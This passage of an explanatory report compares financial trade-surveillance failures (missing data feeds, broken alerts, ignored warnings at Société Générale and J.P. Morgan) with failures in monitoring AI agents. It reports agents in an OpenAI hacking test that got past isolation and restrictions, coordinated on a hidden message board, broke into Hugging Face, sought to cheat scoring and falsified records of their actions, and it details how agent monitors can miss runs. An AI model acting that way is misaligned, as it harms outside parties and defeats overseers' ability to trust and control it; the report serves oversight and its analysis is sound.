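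The mistake made little difference for bonds that Firm B traded almost every day. Suppose there were 100 suspicious trades, 80 of them in bonds the firm traded on 95% of days and 20 in bonds it traded on 40% of days. If the firm was no more likely to trade a bond on the day of a price move than on any other day, the faulty alert would catch 76 of the first group and 8 of the second. Reviewers would receive 84 true alerts and have no reason to suspect that 16 were missing. Precision might not change, because the mistake removes false alerts as well as true ones.

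Firm B's alerts did include real suspicions, some of which it reported to the FCA, and this convinced the firm that the alert worked. The fault had existed for several years when someone on the trading side raised a concern about a trade. The compliance team looked for the matching alert, found none, and so discovered the fault.

Firm C let some clients send orders directly to a trading venue instead of through its own systems. A separate data feed was supposed to deliver those orders to the firm's surveillance system every day. For several years Firm C wrongly believed that this was happening. Orders sent through the firm's own systems still raised alerts, which may have reassured its staff. The FCA has seen similar gaps at other firms.

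The alerts at Firms B and C showed that part of each system worked, but they contained no information about the rarely traded bonds or the directly connected clients. Even a perfect review of every alert would therefore not have revealed either fault.

### J.P. Morgan's "golden source"

J.P. Morgan had a gap like Firm C's, but much larger. The main account is *Order Instituting Proceedings* (2024), from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC regulates US markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now.

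Around 2014, J.P. Morgan began monitoring futures trading with another company's surveillance system. The bank misconfigured some of the data feeds, so the system never received complete records. Between 2014 and 2021, the bank failed to monitor billions of order messages on one US exchange, more than 99% of the total. According to the bank, most of them came from three algorithmic trading firms that used its sponsored access to the exchange.

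Every quarter, J.P. Morgan checked whether some of its surveillance systems had received complete records. But it left out feeds directly from exchanges because it assumed that an exchange was a "golden source" whose data needed no testing. Even if an exchange's records are accurate, some may not reach the bank's surveillance system.

In September 2020, while the gap was still open, J.P. Morgan settled a CFTC case over spoofing in precious metals and US Treasury futures. As part of the settlement, it described improvements to its surveillance, saying that its systems now covered trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges and used three main types of SMARTS alert to detect spoofing and layering. Nobody could have told from these numbers that nearly all the orders from one exchange were missing. The bank later told the CFTC that it had not known about the gap at the time. The CFTC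 charged it with failing to supervise its business, not with making false statements.

J.P. Morgan discovered the problem in June 2021 while connecting to a new exchange. It then reviewed its surveillance worldwide and found gaps of varying sizes on at least 30 trading venues. It told the CFTC the same year and says it had closed the gaps by 2023.

Three regulators penalized JPMorgan in 2024. The Federal Reserve imposed $98.2 million (BankersOnline, *Fed fines JPMorgan Chase & Co. $98.2M for inadequate monitoring*, 2024), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, imposed $250 million (OCC (2024)). The CFTC imposed $200 million but gave the bank credit for $50 million of each of the other two payments. This reduced the total the bank paid from $548 million to about $448 million.

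J.P. Morgan admitted the CFTC's findings about the size and causes of the gaps. A spokesperson said the bank's own review of the missing data had found no employee misconduct and no harm to clients or the market, according to Banking Dive. The OCC's *Consent Order* required the bank to look back for any misconduct it had missed, and barred it from adding trading venues without the OCC's agreement. The OCC ended the order in March 2026 without giving a reason, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026).

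### Faults that arrive with a new system

IFP Securities, a Florida broker with about 290 registered representatives, used automated alerts to supervise its sales advice. The alerts were supposed to identify clients who quickly switched between mutual funds, or who sold unit investment trusts (funds with a fixed end date) early. Such trades can cost clients fees while earning the broker commission. This misconduct differs from market manipulation, but the surveillance can fail in the same way.

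IFP Securities changed its surveillance vendor in November 2022. The change unintentionally stopped its alerts from working properly until 2025, according to FINRA, which fined the firm $100,000. Supervisors were meant to review trades daily, but thousands that should have raised alerts did not get a proper review, according to FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $100k fine on IFP Securities*.

Unlike Firms A, B and C, IFP knew about its fault for part of this time and was working with the vendor to fix it. Its mistake was to have no other review in the meantime. A total of 5,000 trades over three years would be about seven per working day, few enough that one supervisor with a list of recent fund sales and purchases could probably have checked them by hand.

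Another US broker, Outset Global Trading, outgrew its manual review of each day's trades and introduced an automated system in August 2024. The system did not capture options trades until December 2025. FINRA fined the firm $130,000 for this and other weaknesses in its programme for detecting suspicious activity.

### Why reviewing thresholds doesn't reveal missing data

Most firms test their alerts. The nine investment banks in the FCA's 2023 review described how they tested their alerts for front-running, or trading ahead of a client's order to profit from its effect on the price. Most had formal procedures for what to test and how often, while the rest had only partly formal procedures or none.

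Banks could test an alert's thresholds, logic, code or data, but about half concentrated on thresholds. Banks that tested thresholds separately generally tested them more often than the other parts. This matters because several of the worst faults were in the code or the data, though the FCA acknowledges that a review of nine firms and one type of alert is limited.

A threshold review can find some serious problems. TradingBlock, a US broker, had a spoofing alert that triggered only if a client cancelled the misleading order within seconds of the genuine trade. In rarely traded options, a spoofer may leave the order open for minutes, and the firm missed one client who was spoofing in such options. FINRA fined TradingBlock $210,000 for this and other failings. A reviewer could have found the problem by comparing the time limit with how those options trade.

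The same review would not have helped Firm C, because its system could not have raised an alert about orders it never received, even with every threshold at zero. At Firm B, a threshold review might have made things worse, because an analyst who saw few alerts on rarely traded bonds could have concluded that there was little insider dealing in them.

These problems are still common enough to concern the FCA. Its 2026 priorities mention incomplete or inaccurate data feeds and weak testing of surveillance models at some firms, according to Reed Smith.

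### Checks that would have found the faults

The most direct check for missing data is to count the records. Each day, the firm compares each exchange's count of order messages with the number its own surveillance system received. It should do this separately for every feed, because a total can hide a small feed that has stopped. If a firm expects 10 million messages and receives 9.99 million, the missing 10,000 could be everything one client sent.

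The two counts must come from independent sources. If the firm takes both from the file it loads into the surveillance system, they will match even when half of the orders never reached the file. The firm also needs a complete list of its feeds, since nobody will count records from a venue that isn't on the list. The OCC therefore required J.P. Morgan to keep an accurate inventory of trading venues and to reconcile order and trade data automatically.

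Firm B had all the data it needed, so counting would not have helped, but a seeded test might have. In a seeded test, the firm inserts a known example of prohibited conduct and checks that an alert reaches a reviewer. A single example is enough to show that an alert is completely broken, and seeded tests can also help estimate recall. At Firm A, an invented purchase followed by an invented news story and price jump would have exposed the fault on the first day.

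The test example has to enter the system where real data enter. If Firm C had inserted a test order after the point where the client feed was supposed to join the system, the test would have passed. The example also has to resemble the cases that might fail. Firm B's alert would have passed a test with a frequently traded bond but failed one with a bond that the firm did not trade on the day of the price move.

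A firm with 30 venues and five types of alert would need 150 seeded tests to cover every combination. Software could run these overnight, using a test account that cannot send orders to the market. Someone should receive a warning whenever an expected alert fails to arrive, because otherwise the tests themselves could stop running without anyone noticing.

A regression test repeats old cases after a change to check that the results are still the same. IFP could have run a month of past trades through both the old and the new system and compared the alerts. The FCA suggests that firms also consider regression tests when they change other systems that might affect surveillance. For example, an update to a trading desk's software could change the format of its order records. However, a regression test would not have caught Firm B's fault, which was there from the start, because the earlier results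 used for comparison would have been faulty too.

Finally, a firm can investigate long periods without alerts. If an alert normally triggers λ times a month, and the alerts are independent, the probability of no alerts in t months is e^(−λt). For an alert that normally triggers once a month, the probability is about 5% for three months without an alert and about 0.25% for six. Firm A could have estimated its expected alert rate by counting past news stories that came with large price moves. Even at an expected rate of one alert every three months, the probability of none in three years would be about six in a million.

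Silence is much less informative for rare alerts. An alert that normally triggers once a year has a 5% chance of staying silent for three years even when it is working, so the firm should rely on seeded tests instead. Real alerts also tend to come in clusters, which makes long gaps more common than the formula suggests. And the firm has to check each feed and instrument type separately for silence, because Firms B and C were receiving plenty of alerts overall.

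| Firm and fault | How long it lasted | Check most likely to find it | Check that could miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A: news feed switched off | Over three years | Seeded test before launch, or investigating silence | Counting orders, which all arrived |
| Firm B: extra condition in the code | Several years | Seeded test with a rarely traded bond | Regression test against earlier results |
| Firm C: client orders missing | Several years | Counting records for each feed | Seeded test inserted after the missing feed |
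| J.P. Morgan: exchange data missing | 2014 to 2021 on one exchange | Comparing counts with the exchange's own | Reconciliation that leaves out exchange feeds |
| IFP: alerts faulty after a vendor change | November 2022 to 2025 | Regression test on the old and new systems | Counting trades, if they all arrived |
| Outset: options trades missing | August 2024 to December 2025 | Counting records for each product | Seeded test that uses only shares |

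In the cases where regulators describe how a firm found its fault, none of these checks revealed it. Firm A found its fault after an enquiry from the FCA, Firm B after hearing from its trading side, and J.P. Morgan while connecting to a new exchange.

More testing can cause delays. The FCA found that some firms' approval processes are slow, with many steps. If a firm needs months of approvals to correct one line of code, the alert stays broken for those months. Firms may do better to run simple automated tests every day and reserve formal review for larger changes.

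### The same faults in agent monitoring

An agent monitor also depends on other software to record and deliver each run. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a safeguard failure that resembles the trading cases, which The Next Web described in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Anthropic uses classifiers to block conversations that could help someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, this protection did not work on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no flagged conversations reached a reviewer. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. These were conversations with people, not agent runs, but the same kind of fault could affect the monitoring of agents.

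Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could use Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors and its own teams had written on the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

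In February 2026, while the gap was open, Anthropic published a risk report that did not consider these platforms. It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also concluded that it was now more likely to have other unknown gaps of this kind. J.P. Morgan's experience supports that conclusion, since one discovery led it to gaps on at least 30 venues.

A developer can look for missing runs by comparing the monitor's count of runs with a count from the servers that run the AI model. The servers' count is a good independent source because an agent can't do anything without calling a model, but it would miss runs that use a downloaded model running entirely on an employee's computer. Suppose the counts for one day are as follows.

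| Type of agent | Runs counted by the model servers | Runs the monitor reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared coding agents | 48,000 | 48,000 |
| Customer-service agents | 1,950 | 1,950 |
| Employees' local setups | 50 | 0 |

The monitor has reviewed 99.9% of all runs but none of the local ones. The small share that OpenAI did not monitor also came mostly from similar setups. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies publish the share of output they monitor for each type of deployment, which would let outsiders see such a gap.

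The monitor can also receive an incomplete record of a run. If a developer gives an agent a new tool but does not connect it to the log, the trajectory will leave out everything the agent does with that tool. A software update might rename the field that contains the agent's commands, so the monitor receives blanks. Or the software might cut off the end of a trajectory that is too long for the monitor to read. In each case the monitor would still return a verdict, and it could still raise good alerts about other runs.

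| Fault | Check |
|---|---|
| Calls to a tool are not logged | Compare the tool's own record of calls with the calls in the trajectories |
| Local setups are outside coverage | Compare runs on the model servers with runs the monitor reviewed, for each type of setup |
| The log format changes | Rerun saved test cases after every update, and reject records with blank required fields |
| Long trajectories lose their ending | Compare the number of actions recorded with the number the monitor received, and put seeded examples at different points in long runs |
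| A new model replaces the monitor | Run the old and new monitors on the same saved trajectories and compare their verdicts |

A record that fails one of these checks should count as unreviewed, not as harmless. The developer can then correct the record and resend it to the monitor, or ask a person to read it. If a whole type of setup has lost coverage, the developer may need to restrict what agents in that setup can do until monitoring resumes. IFP continued for years without a substitute, and an agent with access to important systems could do much more damage in that time.

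OpenAI and Anthropic already run a form of seeded test on their internal monitors. They write synthetic transcripts in which an agent does something harmful, then check whether the monitor flags them. According to GovAI, Anthropic publishes the share that its monitors flag but not the share that reaches a human reviewer. Later filters can discard transcripts that the monitor has flagged. If a monitor flagged 95% of the examples and the next filter kept 60% of those, only 57% would reach a person, but a test of the monitor alone would still show 95%.

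Replacing the monitor's model is the hardest of these changes to test, because the new model is supposed to give different verdicts in some cases. It may be better overall and still miss something the old model caught, so the developer should read the cases where the two monitors disagree, and could keep the old one running alongside the new one until the reasons are clear. The comparison also needs enough examples. If the old monitor flags 95 of 100 seeded examples and the new one flags 88, the difference could easily be chance, but with 950 and 880 out of 1,000, it almost certainly isn't.

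## Why do correct warnings go unanswered?

Surveillance can work as designed and still fail to stop anything. Staff at Knight Capital generally did not read the firm's warning emails, and Velocity Clearing closed most of its alerts without investigating them. For a year and a half, staff at the French bank Société Générale asked one trader about the warnings he triggered and accepted his explanations. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff investigated a correct alert about AI agents in a hacking test and let the test continue. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into another company's systems.

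### Jérôme Kerviel and the 74 alerts

Jérôme Kerviel worked on Société Générale's Delta One trading desk, which had a risk limit of €125 million. He mainly quoted prices for turbo warrants, a type of option that lapses if a price crosses a set level, and hedged the bank's risk. According to *Mission Green* (2008), the bank's internal inspection report, Kerviel began making secret bets on share prices in 2005 and very large ones on share indexes in 2007. One of these reached €30 billion that October. He ended 2007 with a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion, then built a new position of €49 billion in less than three weeks. The bank discovered it on 20 January 2008 and sold it over the next three days at a loss of €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the earlier profit.

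This was unauthorised trading, not market manipulation, and the warnings came from accounting and risk controls, not trade surveillance software. But the people who received them faced the same decision as any reviewer of alerts.

Kerviel made his real positions look hedged by recording fictitious trades in the opposite direction. He cancelled each one before anyone would normally ask the counterparty to confirm it, then entered a new one. The inspectors found 947 of these trades, along with others that hid his profits. The fictitious trades left traces throughout the bank's records, such as missing counterparty names and trading results that did not match the accounts.

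The inspectors counted 74 alerts from June 2006 to January 2008. They defined an alert as an exchange of emails about Kerviel's trades that involved a control department and revealed an anomaly. They linked 39 alerts directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and could not establish a link for the other ten.

| What the control checked | Alerts | Direct link to the fraud | Why the matter went no further |
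|---|---|---|---|
| Market risk and limits | 25 | 2 | Staff blamed recurring problems in recording trades |
| Trading results against the accounts | 13 | 12 | Staff did not verify Kerviel's explanations, and managers who heard of the problem did not react |
| Trades with missing or provisional details | 10 | 9 | Staff did not verify the explanations or tell their managers |
| Large changes in account balances | 7 | 0 | Staff checked only that internal records matched the balances |
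| Details of newly entered trades | 6 | 3 | Staff did not verify the explanations or tell their managers |
| Trades with a subsidiary of the bank | 5 | 5 | Staff accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Five other controls | 8 | 8 | Staff usually accepted a correction, but one alert exposed the fraud |

This averages roughly four alerts a month about Kerviel, which was a manageable number. But the same staff also handled anomalies from other traders, and the inspectors counted the alerts in hindsight.

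### The explanations staff accepted

Some of the anomalies were hard to explain innocently. In May 2007 staff noticed a trade due to mature on a Saturday. In June the bank's accounts differed from those of its subsidiary by €1.1 billion on one set of trades and €0.5 billion on another, and in July by €0.8 billion. The department that found these differences asked the operations division about them, as its procedures required, and was told that they came from an error in the counterparty. The department did not tell more senior managers, because the procedures did not require it to.

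In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to the bank about Kerviel's trading. One question mentioned the purchase of 6,000 index futures, worth nearly €1.2 billion, in two hours. The compliance department passed Kerviel's explanations to his manager as a check. The explanations did not fully answer Eurex's questions, and the manager did not react.

Kerviel also forged seven emails to support his answers. But he often didn't need forgeries, because the control staff saw their task as making the records agree. If a fictitious trade caused a discrepancy, he could cancel the trade, and the records would then match just as they would after someone corrected an honest mistake.

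His managers had other reasons to look more closely. His reported trading profit rose from €7 million in 2006 to €43 million in 2007, or 59% of his desk's total. He attributed €25 million of this to a strategy that, by the inspectors' calculations, had earned him about €3 million. He was also reluctant to take holidays. Holidays can serve as a control because a colleague who takes over may notice something wrong. The head of Delta One raised this reluctance with him four times and accepted his father's death as an explanation.

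### Two reviews of the same eight trades

The fraud came to light after two teams looked into the same eight fictitious trades. On 7 January 2008 the risk department's daily report showed an exposure to a broker that Kerviel had named as the counterparty. It was so large that staff suspected an error. The next day, a support team within Kerviel's division asked him about it. The person who received his answer later admitted that they had not understood it. Kerviel cancelled the trades on 9 January, the exposure disappeared from the report, and on 10 January the staff considered the matter closed.

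However, the accounting department had received a copy of the records on 8 January, before Kerviel cancelled the trades. It used them to calculate how much capital banking rules required the bank to hold, and on 15 January it found that the eight trades had greatly increased the figure. Because the calculation was for the end of December, the accountants still had to explain the trades even though he had since cancelled them.

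The accountants didn't understand Kerviel's explanations either, but they asked more senior colleagues and called a meeting. Kerviel then named a different counterparty and sent a forged document to support his claim. On 18 January a manager on the trading side took over the case and suggested phoning the supposed counterparty the next day. The call showed that the trades were fictitious.

The comparison supports having reviewers outside the business, since the team in Kerviel's division closed the alert and the accountants did not. But the accountants also had to explain a figure, and someone from the trading side proposed the decisive call. Asking someone other than Kerviel may have been the most useful step.

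The delay in responding was expensive. If Kerviel built the €49 billion position evenly over the 13 trading days from 2 to 18 January, he added about €3.8 billion a day, and more than half of the total came after the first team closed its alert.

### Why nobody added the alerts up

In July 2008 the Commission bancaire, which supervised French banks, reprimanded Société Générale and fined it €4 million. According to the Commission's decision, published in the *Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire* (2008), the alerts stayed separate because the bank had organised its control teams by product, so none of them could see all of a desk's unresolved anomalies. The bank also had no system for noticing that one trader was responsible for an unusual number of them. The teams were busy with routine processing and had little training in recognising fraud.

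Kerviel took advantage of this by varying his fictitious trades, so that he rarely had to explain himself to the same person twice. His managers could have connected more of the alerts, but supervision was weak. His direct manager left in January 2007, and the bank did not fill the post until April. In March Kerviel approved the results of his own main trading account. The new manager had no trading experience and did not analyse the team's positions or profits in detail.

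The inspectors found that control staff had rarely broken the bank's procedures. The Commission bancaire still held the bank responsible, because the procedures were written with too little attention to fraud. The bank's internal auditors had already recommended stronger checks on confirmations and cancelled trades, but the bank was slow to act because it underestimated the operational risks of desks with less market risk.

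Adding up alerts by trader would have produced false positives too. After the fraud, the inspectors searched the bank's trading businesses for the techniques Kerviel had used and for similar warning signs. They identified 315 people who needed a closer look and found no other fraud of this kind. If each review cost €10,000, all 315 would have cost about €3 million, a tiny fraction of the bank's €4.9 billion loss. A search designed before anyone knew Kerviel's methods might have worked less well.

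Whether Kerviel's superiors missed the warnings is disputed. He insisted that they knew about his excesses, and they denied it. The inspectors found no evidence that they knew of his hidden positions, although an earlier manager had tolerated smaller bets that Kerviel closed within the day. Mediapart's *Questions grow over SocGen's 2.2 billion euro tax rebate* describes a report that cites the growing number of alerts in 2007 as a reason to doubt the denials. If Kerviel was telling the truth, sending his managers more alerts would have achieved little.

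### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and outside researchers examined the agents' behaviour in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of how staff handled the alerts comes from OpenAI alone.

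The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI intended to isolate them from each other and from the internet, but Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, and agents with these tasks often looked for ways to cheat.

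| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and an improvised message board, and advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4 July | An internal software service failed under heavy use by the agents | On 5 July staff found signs that an intruder had gained administrator access, and took the service offline |
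| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations, having rebuilt the service with new restrictions |
| 8 July | Agents got around the restrictions, reached the internet and started a new message board | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | No response reported |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident | On 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data were affected |
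| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged further unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff stopped the evaluation and by 20 July had linked it to the break-in |

Even earlier, in late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed unauthorised internet access. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

OpenAI had left out several safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests and without the standard instructions to stay within bounds. They also lacked "auto-review", in which a second AI model checks risky actions before they take effect. OpenAI was using the monitor that reads agents' written reasoning, but had concentrated it on internal coding agents, not research runs.

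After the incident, OpenAI tested what these safeguards might have done. In preliminary experiments, its standard instructions and agent software cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems by more than 99%. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI checked. OpenAI also says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI ran these tests itself, already knowing what to look for. The monitoring tool it had in June gave two weeks' warning, so another alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the evaluation.

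### How the two failures compare

At Société Générale, each control team was responsible for a particular discrepancy. Deciding whether Kerviel was honest was his manager's job, and the manager trusted his answers. OpenAI's responders treated the events of June and July as security problems, although those events were also evidence about how the models behaved. The company has since acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident.

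Reviewers in both organisations also had little clear authority to stop the activity. Société Générale's risk staff told Kerviel and his managers when he exceeded a limit, then checked that the figure came back down. The Commission bancaire found that the bank treated its limits as warning signs instead of binding rules. At OpenAI, the on-call staff advised on whether to stop the run. OpenAI does not say who had the authority to make the final decision, but it has since promised to clarify who can pause or end an activity and who must approve restarting it.

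OpenAI had fewer alerts to connect than Société Générale, but its teams still failed to pass on information. The responders on 27 June knew about the message board, but the leaders in charge of incident response on 5 and 6 July did not know that it existed or why communication between agents mattered. So they approved repairs to a damaged service without the evidence that many agents were working together. Even after Hugging Face announced its incident, nobody at OpenAI made the connection for four days.

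The two organisations also accepted explanations that identified the source of a problem without showing that it was harmless. Société Générale's staff learned that a discrepancy came from a particular trade, and OpenAI's staff learned that the network activity came from a particular evaluation. The alert may have seemed less serious because a hacking test is expected to produce activity that looks like hacking. OpenAI then repaired the weakness the agents had used in June. Like cancelling a trade, this removed the anomaly but not its cause, and agents found another weakness within a day of the restart.

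An agent's own record may not settle the matter either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the record of some of their actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The cases they found were obvious, small-scale tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so a reviewer would be wise to compare the transcript with records the agent could not have changed.

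### Independent reviewers

Financial rules are meant to separate the people who check trades from the people who make them. French rules already required strict independence between these groups while Kerviel was trading. His assistant belonged to the operations division, which was formally separate from the trading desk, but the Commission bancaire found that the assistants lacked the necessary independence in practice. Société Générale's inspectors found that this assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades. They could not question the assistant, and left it to the courts to decide whether there had been collusion.

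FINRA bars supervisors from reporting to the people they supervise. This protects a reviewer from a boss who wants an alert dropped, but the reviewer may still depend on the trader for information. Firms can reduce that dependence by letting reviewers contact counterparties directly, requiring traders to take holidays, and preventing traders from changing the records reviewers rely on. Société Générale had a project to stop traders from entering their own trades, but it was not due to cover Kerviel's desk until 2008.

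An AI developer could apply the same principle by having someone outside the team running an evaluation decide whether it may continue. This person would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a poor explanation, and access to logs from outside the agents' environment. However, an outsider may take longer to understand an unusual experiment and may stop a harmless one.

### Deadlines, written reasons and the duty to report

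A deadline can keep an alert from waiting indefinitely, but staff who only have to close alerts quickly may accept the first explanation they hear. The team that closed the alert about Kerviel's eight trades did so within three days. A safer rule is to escalate any alert still unexplained at the deadline, or to suspend the activity that triggered it.

UK rules require a written analysis of each suspicious case, which lets a second person check the decision and helps the firm notice when it keeps accepting the same excuse. But a written analysis can also spread a false explanation. In January 2008, staff at Société Générale forwarded one another's emails about the eight trades, including a statement that the bank had received confirmations, which were in fact forged. A useful closure note would therefore record who supplied each piece of evidence and how the reviewer checked it. The trader's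 claim that the counterparty was wrong would not be enough to close an alert, but a telephone call in which the counterparty confirmed the trade might be.

The legal duty to report suspicion gives reviewers a reason to act even when their employer would prefer that they stay silent, and it brings in a regulator that may have related information. But most of the staff who questioned Kerviel thought they were correcting errors, so they might not have had a suspicion to report. A firm can partly solve this by setting objective triggers for escalation, such as any unexplained difference above €100 million or a third anomaly from the same trader in a month.

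The evidence that these remedies work is mostly indirect. Independent checking of Kerviel's eight trades succeeded where an internal review had failed, but that is only one example. The reports that the FCA receives show that firms report suspicions, but not how much misconduct the reports prevent. After the fraud, Société Générale's board asked the accounting firm PwC to assess the bank's plans for improving its controls, and the Commission bancaire took the bank's quick response into account when it set the fine. Neither step measured whether staff later handled alerts better. A firm could measure this itself by running seeded tests with plausible but false explanations and counting how many its reviewers accept.

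### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitor detects concerning behaviour. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, who may end the experiment. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on tools to stop evaluations automatically if nobody answers, and on a list of behaviours that staff must escalate.

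Under this rule, the responders on 27 June would probably have had to pause the run, because they had confirmed the suspicious activity was real. They would not have needed to prove that the agents were dangerous. This lower standard makes sense because a pause usually costs much less than a break-in. If a pause costs £10,000 and a break-in costs £10 million, pausing is worthwhile if it has more than about a 0.1% chance of preventing a break-in.

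The rule will be harder to follow if the monitor sends many false alerts. Suppose it sends 50 serious alerts a day and staff can rule out 45 of them in time. The other five would lead to pauses costing £50,000 a day. Those pauses would be worthwhile if they prevented one break-in every 200 days. But researchers whose work stopped five times a day would probably press for exceptions, and reviewers might start to accept weaker explanations. OpenAI has not published how often the rule has led to a pause, or how often staff have overridden it.

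## How do traders adapt to avoid detection, and can detectors keep up?

A trader who learns that some conduct raises alerts can disguise it, or keep doing it and explain it away, as Jérôme Kerviel did. In two of the best-known spoofing cases, the traders barely disguised their orders and still kept spoofing for years.

### What public findings show about evasion

Staying below a threshold is the simplest form of evasion, but it is hard to prove that a trader did it deliberately. The client whom TradingBlock's alert missed had left misleading orders open for longer than the alert's time limit. That may have been luck, because traders outside a firm don't normally know its thresholds. A regulator doesn't need to prove that a trader knew the threshold, because spoofing is illegal whether or not it raises an alert.

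Traders can also avoid detection by spreading their misconduct over time. In its oversight report of December 2025, FINRA criticised firms whose reviews ignored patterns over several days or across different types of alert. SpeedRoute had a rule of ignoring clients with only a few alerts in a day or a week, so clients who spread out their misconduct could escape review.

Some pump-and-dump schemes now happen later than they used to. The organisers of these schemes push up the price of a share they own, often by misleading other investors, and then sell. FINRA had warned about such schemes in small companies that had just listed on an exchange. It now sees fewer suspected cases at the time of listing and more of them months later, sometimes several in the same company. An alert that covered only newly listed shares would miss the later cases, although FINRA doesn't attribute the change to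 surveillance. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that FINRA uses the 2027 edition of its oversight report to ask firms to tighten their controls on AI and fraud.

A spoofer who imitates a market maker is harder to find in enforcement records, because a good imitation looks like legitimate trading. Traders can also move incriminating conversations to channels their firm doesn't monitor, which hides evidence of their intentions but leaves their orders on record.

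### Navinder Sarao

Navinder Sarao traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) from his home in London. He specialised in E-minis, which are futures on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. In June 2009 he asked a software company for a program that could enter several orders at once and cancel them if the market price came close to theirs, according to the Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2015).

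Sarao's program typically placed four to six large sell orders a few price steps above the lowest offer. It moved them with the price, so they stayed visible but were unlikely to trade. The orders made supply look larger and pushed the price down, while Sarao sold contracts and bought them back more cheaply. When he switched the program off, the price usually recovered, and he profited from that too.

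The trader's layering was not subtle. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) compares his orders with those of other traders on 12 days.

| | Sarao's layering orders | Other traders' orders |
|---|---|---|
| Average size | 504 contracts | 7 contracts |
| Average modifications per order | 161 | Fewer than 1 |
| Cancelled without trading | Over 99% | Under 49%, for orders of similar size |

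Even so, a badly designed alert could have missed these orders. On 4 May 2010 the program placed 141 orders and modified them 12,693 times, so a detector that ignored modifications would have missed nearly all of this activity. The program also ran for more than six minutes at a time on average, so an alert for orders cancelled within seconds of entry would have missed most of its orders.

Exchanges did notice Sarao, and more than once.

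| Date | Warning or enquiry | Sarao's response |
|---|---|---|
| March 2009 | CME contacted him about orders he entered and cancelled before the market opened | None reported |
| March 2010 | CME told his broker about 1,613 error messages in five minutes, all for orders no longer in the book | He apologised and claimed he had been showing a friend what high-frequency traders do |
| May 2010 | CME wrote that it expected traders to enter orders in good faith | He told his broker that he had phoned CME and insulted it |
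| July 2010 | The exchange Eurex asked whether he entered and deleted orders automatically | He claimed to do it all by hand |
| May 2014 | The FCA sent him questions on the CFTC's behalf | He called himself "an old school point and click prop trader" |

CME's 2010 letter was dated May 6, the day of the "Flash Crash", when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Sarao's program ran for more than two hours that day, and its orders made up 20 to 29% of E-mini sell orders in the book. He cancelled them at 1:40 p.m., shortly before the steepest fall. The CFTC concluded that he had contributed to an imbalance between buy and sell orders, which was one of several causes of the crash.

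He used the program on at least 442 trading days and traded through four brokers. He made about $40 million in profit from E-minis between 2010 and 2014.

The complaint against Sarao describes how investigators proved the case in more detail than what first drew their attention to him. Every order on CME carried a code that identified the trader, and one broker's records also named the software used. These records showed that over 99% of the layering orders came from the automated program, which he rarely used for anything else. Consultants examined almost 400 days of his trading and found layering on about 63% of them. In 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, according to the CFTC. He also admitted the allegations in the CFTC's complaint, according to Hedgeweek, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million.

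Better detection might not have stopped Sarao sooner. In March 2010, a compliance officer at his broker saw that he was using an automated program to delete huge numbers of orders. Four months later, Sarao told Eurex that he deleted orders only by hand. Anyone who compared his statement with what the officer had seen would have had good reason to investigate, almost five years before US authorities charged him.

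### J.P. Morgan's metals and Treasuries desks

J.P. Morgan's traders did even less to hide their spoofing. From 2008 to 2016, traders in precious metals and US Treasury futures, including the heads of both desks, placed hundreds of thousands of spoof orders, according to the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* (2020).

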